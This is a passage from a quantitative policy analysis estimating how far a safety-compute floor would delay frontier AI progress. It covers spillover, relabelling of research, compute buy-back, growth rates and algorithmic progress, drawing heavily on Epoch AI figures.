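| Capability research | 3.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Both in proportion | 1.8 months | 1.0 month |
| Customers | none | progress about half a month earlier |

In the last row, the floor slightly speeds up capabilities because the compute comes from customers and some of the benefit goes to capability research. This matters to anyone who supports a floor mainly to slow the frontier. With spillover, the AI Futures Project's full floors also leave this company with the equivalent of about 10 points of capability research instead of 5, which shortens the delay from 17 months to about 12.

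If Gan's model is roughly right, a regulator would gain a lot from measuring spillover, the extent to which safety research also advances capability. Gan tests fixed rules against 13 versions of how safety research might work. With the smaller service budget, and with customers using all the released compute, a regulator who doesn't know which version is true can end up with a risk of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator would accept. Learning whether safety research advances capability removes all of that excess risk, while learning whether it is unproductive removes none.

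Publication discourages abuse, but it may also increase the spillover. Each company would read its rivals' published work, so the whole frontier would gain from five safety programmes at once. It is unclear whether the AI Futures Project's 5 points allow for this.

A company can also relabel ordinary capability research as safety research and keep its full value. If half of the 20 extra points were really capability research, a research-funded floor would cut capability compute by 20 percent instead of 40. Honest mistakes have the same effect. If Dean and Larsen's 6 percent error is taken to mean that auditors wrongly accept six points as safety research, the cut would fall to 28 percent and the delay to 2.4 months.

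Much of this wouldn't require dishonesty. Anthropic currently counts work that serves both purposes equally as capability, which lowers its reported safety share. A company under a floor would have a strong incentive to count the same work as safety, which would raise its reported share without changing what its chips do. Monitoring raises a similar problem. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and Soni reports that the company screens each action before an agent carries it out. This screening makes the agents safer, but it also grows automatically as they do more capability research. A floor that counted it as safety would need to be higher to cut capability compute by the same amount. The AI Futures Project's requirement to publish results would probably exclude most of this screening.

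Outside checks would help with the more obvious cases. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its internal risk teams have, and to have them monitor its compute figures, among other things.

### Buying the compute back

A company can also respond to a floor by getting more chips. If it divides the new chips the same way as the old ones, it needs a third more total compute to undo a 25 percent cut and two thirds more to undo a 40 percent cut.

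The company needs less extra compute if it gives customers none of the new chips. If a 17.5 percent floor would otherwise be met entirely with compute from capability research, the company can restore that research to its original amount with only 15 percent more compute. Safety research gets 17.5 percent of the larger fleet, and customers keep the amount they had. For a 25 percent floor, the company needs 27 percent more compute instead of 67 percent. The extra safety research then costs the company money but doesn't delay capability research.

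Such purchases look affordable next to what companies already spend. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, so 15 percent more would cost around $7.5 billion a year. Getting the chips quickly is harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has consistently had less compute than its customers wanted. A company that already takes nearly every chip it can get has little room to order more, and several companies facing the same floor would all need extra chips at once.

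So a floor that begins without much warning would probably have most of its effect for at least a year. After that, new orders could start to remove the delay, and later models might arrive close to their original dates. If the government announces the floor two years in advance, companies have time to place those orders before it starts. But the orders only reduce the delay if they exceed what the company would have bought without the rule, because the delay formula already includes planned growth.

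Anthropic's existing contracts for computing power, chips and data centres total up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of it conditional, according to a New York Times tally cited by the Indian Express. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the filing redacts the company's own total, and cites an earlier Reuters report, based on a confidential draft, of at least $518 billion in commitments over ten years. About 80 percent of that $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

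Those terms also make it harder for a company to shrink its fleet. If a floor reduced Anthropic's revenue, most of the chips would still arrive, and the company would have to use them, rent them out or pay for them to stand idle. This makes Gan's assumption of a fixed stock of compute more reasonable for the first few years, even in the case where customers pay.

Some companies have quicker ways to replace compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers, while Google and Meta could move chips to their AI labs from other parts of the business without buying any. Labs can also rent from each other. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, now rents part of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. A transfer between two frontier labs restores one lab's research but reduces the other's, while chips from a cloud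 business or another product would raise the total compute available to frontier labs.

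## Which growth rate to use

Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year is for the compute used in final training runs of frontier language models. A safety-compute floor applies to a company's whole fleet of chips, which also runs experiments and serves customers. The fleet can grow at a different rate, and the delay is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth multiple. A 25 percent cut in compute delays progress by 2.1 months if compute grows fivefold a year, and by 3.8 months if it grows 2.5-fold.

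### How Epoch AI measures training compute

Developers of the largest models rarely publish how many operations a training run took. *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's database of AI models, describes how the group estimates this number. The group prefers to count the operations directly. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. Two of the six are used to make a prediction, and four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, each read once, therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

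If the size of the model or its data is secret, the group estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reach in practice. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30 percent of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent, so the true figure could be up to two thirds higher.

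When even the hardware is unknown, the group can infer training compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores are known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. Epoch AI tested this by hiding the compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for one DeepSeek model. The group doesn't use the method for reasoning models because they use extra compute while answering, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how much compute went into training.

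A growth rate can be fairly accurate even if the individual estimates of training compute are loose. Suppose growth is measured from two models released five years apart, and the estimate for the later one is wrong by a factor of three. A true rate of 5 times a year would come out as 4 or 6.2. With dozens of models, independent errors partly cancel, but an error that affects all the recent models in the same direction would remain.

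Epoch AI takes the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of the line is *g*. To get an interval for *g*, it resamples the models at random many times and refits the line each time. In its 2024 analysis, the estimate changed little with the number of models in the ranking but a lot with the starting date. A single line fitted to the top ten language models since mid-2017 gives tenfold growth a year, because language models began small and were catching up with other kinds of AI. When Epoch AI allowed the slope to change once, the change fell around mid-2020, and growth after it was 5.0-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 3.1 to 7.3.

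As a check, the group extrapolated from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations and released in May 2020. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training run would reach 1 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, and at fivefold growth it would reach 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 came out that month, and the group estimates that its training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The November 2026 dashboard uses the top five models and still shows training compute growing fivefold a year since 2020, or doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 4 to 6 times a year. At those rates, a 25 percent cut in training compute would mean a delay of 1.9 to 2.5 months.

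The interval probably understates the uncertainty about 2026, because resampling the known models doesn't account for the missing ones. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train. It had precise estimates for nine of them, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and no estimate for eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coverage has since got worse, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a footnote that data on closed models is limited after early 2025.

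In the second half of 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still xAI's 2025 run for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend had continued, the largest run in November 2026 would have taken around 4 × 10²⁷. Growth may have slowed, but it seems more likely that companies have stopped releasing the details outsiders need to estimate compute. Either way, the fivefold rate for 2026 is mostly an extrapolation.

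### Other rates that could go into the formula

The table shows what a 25 percent cut would cost at the growth rates of several related quantities.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Delay from a 25 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 2.1 months |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, 2024 and 2025 | about 4 times | 2.5 months |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5 times | 2.8 months |
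| Capacity of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.9 months |
| All AI chips in the world, 2025 | about 3 times | 3.1 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 3.8 months |

Fleet growth is the best match for a rule on a company's total compute. If capability research gets a constant share of the fleet, its compute grows as fast as the fleet. The compute of a final training run can grow faster, because the company can also train for longer or give the run a larger share of its chips. The evidence on fleet growth is thin, however. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, and Epoch AI estimates that compute quadrupled each year because newer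 chips do more work per watt.

That gives a delay of 2.5 months, only ten days longer than the figure for training runs, so 2.1 months remains a usable reference value. The gap would matter more for a deep cut. It could also be wider in practice, because OpenAI was changing how it divided its compute between uses. Estimates suggest that research and development fell from about three quarters of its compute in 2024 to half in 2025. If so, its research compute only tripled while its total compute grew 4.5-fold. With research compute tripling each year, a 25 percent cut would cause a delay of 3.1 months.

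A company also doesn't control all of the compute that runs its products. For instance, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to move such compute to research. OpenAI's fleet figures appear to exclude this compute, which might add around 25 percent to the total. Excluding it is probably right for estimating the growth rate of capability compute.

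Spending grows more slowly than compute as long as each dollar buys more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar rises by 49 percent. Together, these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the rate measured from the models. The table's 2.8-month delay is therefore too long unless chips stop getting cheaper.

For whole companies, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With the same gain in performance per dollar, compute would be growing sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. But the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so these compute estimates may be too high for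 that year.

The difference between dollars and chips also explains a much lower estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the company's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but it was comparing spending of around $6 billion in mid-2024 with roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. At that growth rate, the formula would give a delay of 4.4 months. The power figures suggest faster growth and are the better guide to chips.

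Chip sales measure how much new computing power the whole industry adds each quarter. According to Epoch AI, these additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of computing power has grown faster than sales, tripling in 2025, because the surge of 2023 started from a small base. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. One company can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the new chips, so the 2.5-fold rate doesn't describe OpenAI or Anthropic well today, though it may in a few years.

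All of these figures count chips by their peak speed, so they may understate growth. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A 25 percent cut in compute would mean a delay of 2.3 months at the first rate and 3.6 months at the second. The first rate might be a better fit for a company whose research consists largely of running agents.

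### Why the same rule costs more time when growth is slower

A 25 percent cut in compute is about an eighth of an order of magnitude, so the delay is about an eighth of the time a company's compute takes to grow tenfold. That time is 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year and 30 months if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

A regulator who introduces the same floor later, after growth has slowed, should expect a longer delay. A smaller cut is then enough to cause a given delay. For example, a three-month delay takes a 33 percent cut at fivefold growth but only 20 percent at 2.5-fold growth.

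### Why growth may slow

On a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips, a third to longer training runs, and the rest to faster chips. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a company that starts a run commits itself to the chips and methods it has then. A rival that starts later can use better ones and may overtake it.

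A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date and lasts *L* years, and suppose chips and methods together improve at the rate *r*. A longer run performs more operations, in proportion to *L*, but it starts with older technology, which costs it a factor of e^(−*rL*). Its effective compute is therefore proportional to

*L* e^(−*rL*)

which is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI uses threefold yearly improvement in methods and 1.35-fold improvement in chip performance per dollar. That makes *r* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

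The range around that estimate is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027 (90 percent interval: August 2025 to September 2029). After that, if nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a 25 percent cut would delay the final runs by 2.7 months. Developers could offset the slower growth by using more chips per run. The estimate based on OpenAI's fleet wouldn't change, because fleet size doesn't depend on run length.

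Lead times affect the fleet directly. Epoch AI estimates that a lab can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and one that costs $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next step therefore have to wait longer each time. Some data centres are built faster, such as xAI's first Colossus site, which took 122 days, but Epoch's 2026 dashboard still gives a typical build time of 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site.

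A fleet that quadruples every year grows tenfold in 20 months. If each further tenfold increase took a year longer than the last, in line with the group's best guess, the next would take 32 months and the one after it 44 months. Yearly growth would fall to 2.4-fold and then 1.9-fold, and the delay from a 25 percent cut would rise from 2.5 months to 4.0 and then 5.5. If each tenfold increase took only four months longer than the last, the group's smaller figure, the delay would rise to 3.0 months and then 3.5.

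The largest companies will also run out of room to increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, they would reach 100 percent in less than three and a half years. Growth at Google, Meta or other large developers would make them reach the limit sooner.

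The industry could avoid this slowdown by building faster, but it already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. To keep the leading labs' compute growing fourfold a year once they had most of the chips, it would have to more than double that spending every year, even with better chips. The group thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle, however. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from selling the equipment, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at a higher interest rate. This is one case from a year of very fast revenue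 growth, so it is weak evidence about 2029, but it makes a sudden stop in the next year or two less likely.

### Moving more of the fleet into training

Slower growth in the chip fleet doesn't immediately slow growth in the largest training runs, because labs can give those runs a larger share of the chips. Rough arithmetic supports Epoch AI's estimate that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Suppose half the fleet is used for research and development, and final training runs use a tenth of that half, or 5 percent of the fleet. If the fleet grows 2.2-fold a year and final runs grow fivefold, the runs need 11 percent of the fleet after one year, 26 percent after two and 59 percent after three. Experiments would then fall from 45 percent of the fleet to 24 percent after two years, and after three the final runs would need more than all the research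 and development compute.

Moving compute from experiments to final runs does not change the total for capability research, so for a rule on total compute, the growth rate in the formula should still be close to the fleet's. Moving compute from customers to research raises the total, but a minimum share for customers would limit this.

### Calculating the delay when growth slows

The formula −ln(1 − *d*) / *g* needs a small change if *g* varies. The company still has to make up the same factor, so its logarithm of compute still has to rise by −ln(1 − *d*) after the model's original date. One adds up the growth from that date onwards until it reaches this amount:

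∫ *g*(*t*) d*t* from *t*₁ to *t*₂ = −ln(1 − *d*)

Here *t*₁ is the original date and *t*₂ is the new one. Growth before *t*₁ doesn't affect the delay, since it would have happened with or without the rule.

Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold in the first year of a rule, threefold in the second, 2.5-fold in the third and twofold in every later year. To offset a 25 percent cut, the natural logarithm of its compute must rise by 0.288. For a model originally due 11 months into the rule, the last month of the first year supplies 0.116 of that rise. The remaining 0.172 takes 1.9 months at the second year's rate of 0.092 a month, so the total delay is 2.9 months. The table shows the delays for other dates and for a 90 percent cut, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project's full floors would mean for a company that now gives half its compute to capability research.

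| Original date of the model | Growth in the year that follows | Delay from a 25 percent cut | Delay from a 90 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the rule | 4 times | 2.5 months | 22 months |
| One year later | 3 times | 3.1 months | 29 months |
| Two years later | 2.5 times | 3.8 months | 36 months |
| Three years later | 2 times | 5.0 months | 40 months |

With constant fourfold growth, every row would show 2.5 months and 20 months. Dividing by the growth rate on the model's original date is accurate enough for a small cut, because the company catches up before the rate changes much. This method can be badly wrong for a deep cut, because catching up extends into years of slower growth. For the 90 percent cut in the second row, it would give 25 months, which is four months too few.

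The growth rates in this example are illustrative. Judging from the evidence on fleets, chip sales and lead times, a 25 percent cut starting in 2027 would probably delay a frontier model by two to three months at first, and one starting around 2030 might delay it by four months or more. If a company's compute stopped growing before it had risen by the third needed to offset the cut, the model would arrive only if better methods reduced the compute it needed.

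## How much of progress comes from compute

Better methods can make up for a cut in compute even if a company gets no new chips. The basic formula includes this effect only if the better methods themselves come from compute. If methods also improve for other reasons, the compute needed for a given capability falls every month, and the company returns to its original path sooner than the formula predicts.

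### The formula with algorithmic progress

Write the yearly rate of algorithmic progress as *a*, in natural logarithms like *g*. If a given capability needs a third as much compute each year, *a* is ln 3 = 1.10. Effective compute then grows at the rate *g* + *a*. A 25 percent cut in compute lowers effective compute by 25 percent too, so the company still has to make up a factor of 1.33. It now does so at the faster rate:

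delay in years = −ln(1 − *d*) / (*g* + *a*)

When methods also improve, the delay is the basic delay multiplied by *g* / (*g* + *a*), where *g* and *a* are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for compute and methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, a 25 percent cut in compute causes a delay of 0.288 / (1.61 + 1.10) = 0.106 years, or 1.3 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the delay is 1.0 month, about half the basic delay of 2.1 months.

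The fraction *g* / (*g* + *a*) is the share of progress that comes from compute, as long as better methods don't depend on compute. It is 59 percent if methods improve threefold a year and 47 percent if they improve sixfold. A smaller share means a shorter delay, because the rule removes a fixed amount of compute and faster progress from other sources makes up for that loss sooner. If methods don't improve, the logarithm of effective compute rises by 1.61 a year, and the 0.288 that the rule removes is 18 percent of a year's progress. If methods improve threefold a year, it rises by 2.71 a year, and the same loss is 11 percent.

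Algorithmic progress also makes the delay less sensitive to the growth of compute. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the basic delay is 3.8 months, but a threefold yearly improvement in methods shortens it to 1.7 months. Even if compute stopped growing, the company would catch up in 3.1 months. With the same algorithmic progress, a 90 percent cut, roughly the size of the cut under the AI Futures Project's full floors, would cause a delay of 10 months instead of 17.

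These delay estimates assume that the rule doesn't change *a*. They are probably too low, since researchers also need chips to find better methods.

### How fast methods improve

For several years, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the 95 percent interval after a data update runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

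The 2024 model assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. But some labs have better methods than others, and if those labs also use more compute, it is hard to tell whether the methods or the compute produced their results. Parker Whitfill has argued that, for this reason, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study.

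Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often become too easy within a year or two, so long-running data is scarce. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

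They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the capability gained from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Measuring *k* requires models that differ in size but share a recipe. The estimate uses three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average *k* was 0.168. With that value used to calculate *b* for other models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Getting the same yearly gain from compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, so methods and data improved about sixfold a year.

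The result depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate *k*. The estimated improvement is fourfold a year with LLaMA 2, fivefold with LLaMA and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

Much of this uncertainty cancels in the estimate of the delay. A low *k* makes the estimate of algorithmic progress very high, but it also means that the lost compute would have added less capability. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total. A 25 percent cut in compute lowers capability by 0.288 × *k*, or 0.048 units, which is just over a month of progress. The lowest and highest values of *k* give delays of 0.8 and 1.3 months.

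An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, which represents only its author's views, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This is higher partly because it includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Most other estimates only partly cover post-training because companies publish little about its compute use. As a rough check, the essay compares two OpenAI models. Training gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as training GPT-3, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a standard knowledge test, which suggests improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

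The table puts these rates into the formula, with compute growing fivefold a year.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Source of the figure | Compute-driven share | Delay from a 25 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic formula | 100 percent | 2.1 months |
| 2 times a year | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 70 percent | 1.5 months |
| 3 times a year | The 2024 estimate | 59 percent | 1.3 months |
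| 6 times a year | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 47 percent | 1.0 month |
| 10 times a year | Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 41 percent | 0.9 months |
| 50 times a year | High end for both Ho and colleagues and the newsletter | 29 percent | 0.6 months |

Raising the estimate from 2 to 50 times a year shortens the delay by less than a month, because the formula uses logarithms.

The formula depends only on the sum of *g* and *a*, so an estimate of total growth is also enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from cheaper hardware, larger investment and better algorithms, and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the delay would be 1.5 months.

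### Catching up is faster than leading

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got much higher figures in 2025. For each capability level, he found the first model to reach it and tracked how little compute later models needed to do the same. The median result was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average of the same data gave close to 60-fold. Using these rates in the formula would shorten the delay to 0.8 or 0.6 months.

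Estimates of how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability don't belong in a calculation of frontier progress. Catching up is easier than getting there first because developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI, but someone had to train the larger model first. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation can reduce the compute needed for its existing capabilities, but it doesn't help the company reach new ones.

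The choice of starting model can also exaggerate the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month of algorithmic progress implies improvement by a factor of 5¹² a year, or more than 200 million. More likely, xAI used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods.

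### Differences between models are not growth over time

If researchers knew how much of past growth came from compute, the formula wouldn't need *a*, because they could multiply the basic delay by that share. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier, which is not the same as its share of past growth. Multiplying the basic delay by their figure for the latest top model, 88 percent, would give 1.9 months, but that would treat a share of performance differences as a share of growth.

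The data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The analysis converts the scores to log-odds, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 percent. A regression divides each result into four parts. The first depends on the model's compute, and the second depends on its release period, which captures methods the whole field shares. The third depends on the developer, and the remainder is attributed to the individual model.

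Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the differences in performance. Nearly half comes from features of individual models, such as how a developer fine-tuned them. For frontier models, the researchers instead calculate how much compute contributes to each model's predicted result, which is the sum of four parts. Compute's share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

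Compute's share of the differences among models can't be used as its share of growth. Suppose, for example, that labs release four models each year, trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute. In the second year the sizes stay the same, but better methods make every unit three times as effective. On a logarithmic scale, compute explains 96 percent of the differences among the eight models, because the thousandfold range in compute is much larger than the threefold improvement in methods. But compute contributed nothing to growth at the frontier, because the largest run was the same size in both years and the best model improved only through better methods.

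The same problem can make compute look less important than it is. Fine-tuning and specialisation make models of the same size perform differently. This lowers the share of performance differences that compute explains, but it isn't evidence about what drives growth. Using the 32 percent in the formula would give a delay of three weeks, but we have no good reason to believe that number either.

In an appendix, Mertens and colleagues also break down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which was 2.5 points in log-odds. In their breakdown, compute added 2.9 points, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models did.

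But this comparison assumes that training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which were released 19 months apart. At fivefold growth a year, it would have grown only 13-fold. Llama 2 is an odd starting point, because GPT-4 had come out four months earlier with about 25 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The researchers put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Their figures for large closed models come from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they describe these figures as very uncertain. Scaling remains the main source of frontier growth when they leave these models out.

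The regression is more useful than the comparison. It estimates that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so 13-fold growth would raise them by about 0.9. Shared progress and the developer together add 1.0. Compute would then account for a little under half of the total gain, and the delay would be 1.0 month.

Work on time horizons gives a similar split. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this figure with a range of 31 to 71 percent. If compute accounts for the remaining 54 percent, the delay is 1.2 months. Two different measures of performance therefore suggest that compute drives about half of progress, though the regression excludes ten reasoning models. Adding them made frontier progress depend less on scale.

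### Methods that save more at larger scale

These estimates treat better methods and more compute as separate causes of progress. That may be a mistake, because some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Such a method appears to improve as developers scale up, even if nobody changes it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the measured gains. They took the 2024 estimate to imply a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. First they trained small language models and swapped one component at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the parameters or the way the model represents word order. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times predicted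 by multiplying the separate gains.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they compared how two designs respond to more compute: the LSTM, which was common in language models before 2017, and the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the transformer at a low level of performance, and 29 times as much at a higher level. They extrapolated a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. A transformer without later improvements scaled almost as well as a modern one, which suggests that those improvements help about equally at every size.

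The second invention was a better way to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of data. Advice from OpenAI researchers in 2020 had led to models that were too large for their data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and data equally. Following the 2020 advice wastes little compute in the range where the OpenAI researchers tested it, but the waste grows in larger runs.

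Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 training budgets and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla change 3.7, and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 percent of the total.

### What this does to the delay

A cut in compute now has two effects. It makes the training run smaller, and it reduces the advantage of methods that work best at large scale. Let *a*ₛ be the part of measured algorithmic progress that comes from growing compute. The delay becomes

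delay in years = −ln(1 − *d*) / *g* × (*g* + *a*ₛ) / (*g* + *a*)

If none of the measured progress comes from scaling, this formula reduces to the earlier one with *g* + *a*. If all of it does, the last fraction equals 1 and the formula gives the basic delay.

In the experiments comparing the LSTM with the transformer, a transformer given ten times as much compute improves as much as an LSTM given about 24 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, the transformer's advantage therefore grows 1.9-fold a year without any new invention. Measured against the LSTM, this would count as algorithmic progress of 0.62 a year on the logarithmic scale. But a 25 percent cut in compute would also reduce the advantage, by 0.11 on the same scale. Counting compute itself, the total loss would be 0.40 and the total growth 2.23 a year, so the delay would still be 2.1 months.

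The choice of baseline changes the measured progress but not the delay. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, the same series of models improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but shows no improvement when measured against an ordinary modern transformer.

A better way to estimate *a*ₛ is to ask how much progress would remain if compute had stayed fixed. The 88 percent is too high because the transformer would have helped even if training runs had never grown. With compute fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might have been only 20-fold instead of 3,360-fold, so about 63 percent of the progress, measured in logarithms, came from scaling. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* does a similar calculation with a larger total, a 21,400-fold gain by 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold,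 so about half of the progress came from scaling. Methods would have doubled in efficiency about every 13 months instead of every 7.

If half to two thirds of algorithmic progress comes from scaling, a 25 percent cut causes a delay of 1.7 to 1.9 months when methods improve threefold a year, and 1.6 to 1.8 months when they improve sixfold. The earlier disagreement about *a* therefore matters much less to the estimate, because a faster measured rate also means more progress that depends on compute.

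The delay could be longer still. Most of the gain that remains at fixed compute comes from the invention of the transformer, which happened once. If no similar invention follows, one might count only the 2.6-fold gain from everything else, or about 0.09 a year in logarithms. Setting *a* to 0.09 in the simpler formula gives a delay of 2.0 months, almost the basic value.

### How far to trust the scaling explanation

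The experiments behind this were small, with transformers of at most 29 million parameters and final runs that took three days on eight GPUs. Applying the results to 2023 training budgets means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer by 25 percent, keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two inventions still accounted for most of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM, since few people have studied how to scale it.

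Better data is a more serious omission, since the researchers ran no experiments on it. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most software progress may come from data, including carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. It adds that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scaling. If data is now the main source of progress, and better data helps at every scale, the delay would be closer to one month than two. But producing that data can also take a lot of compute, so a cut might slow that work too.

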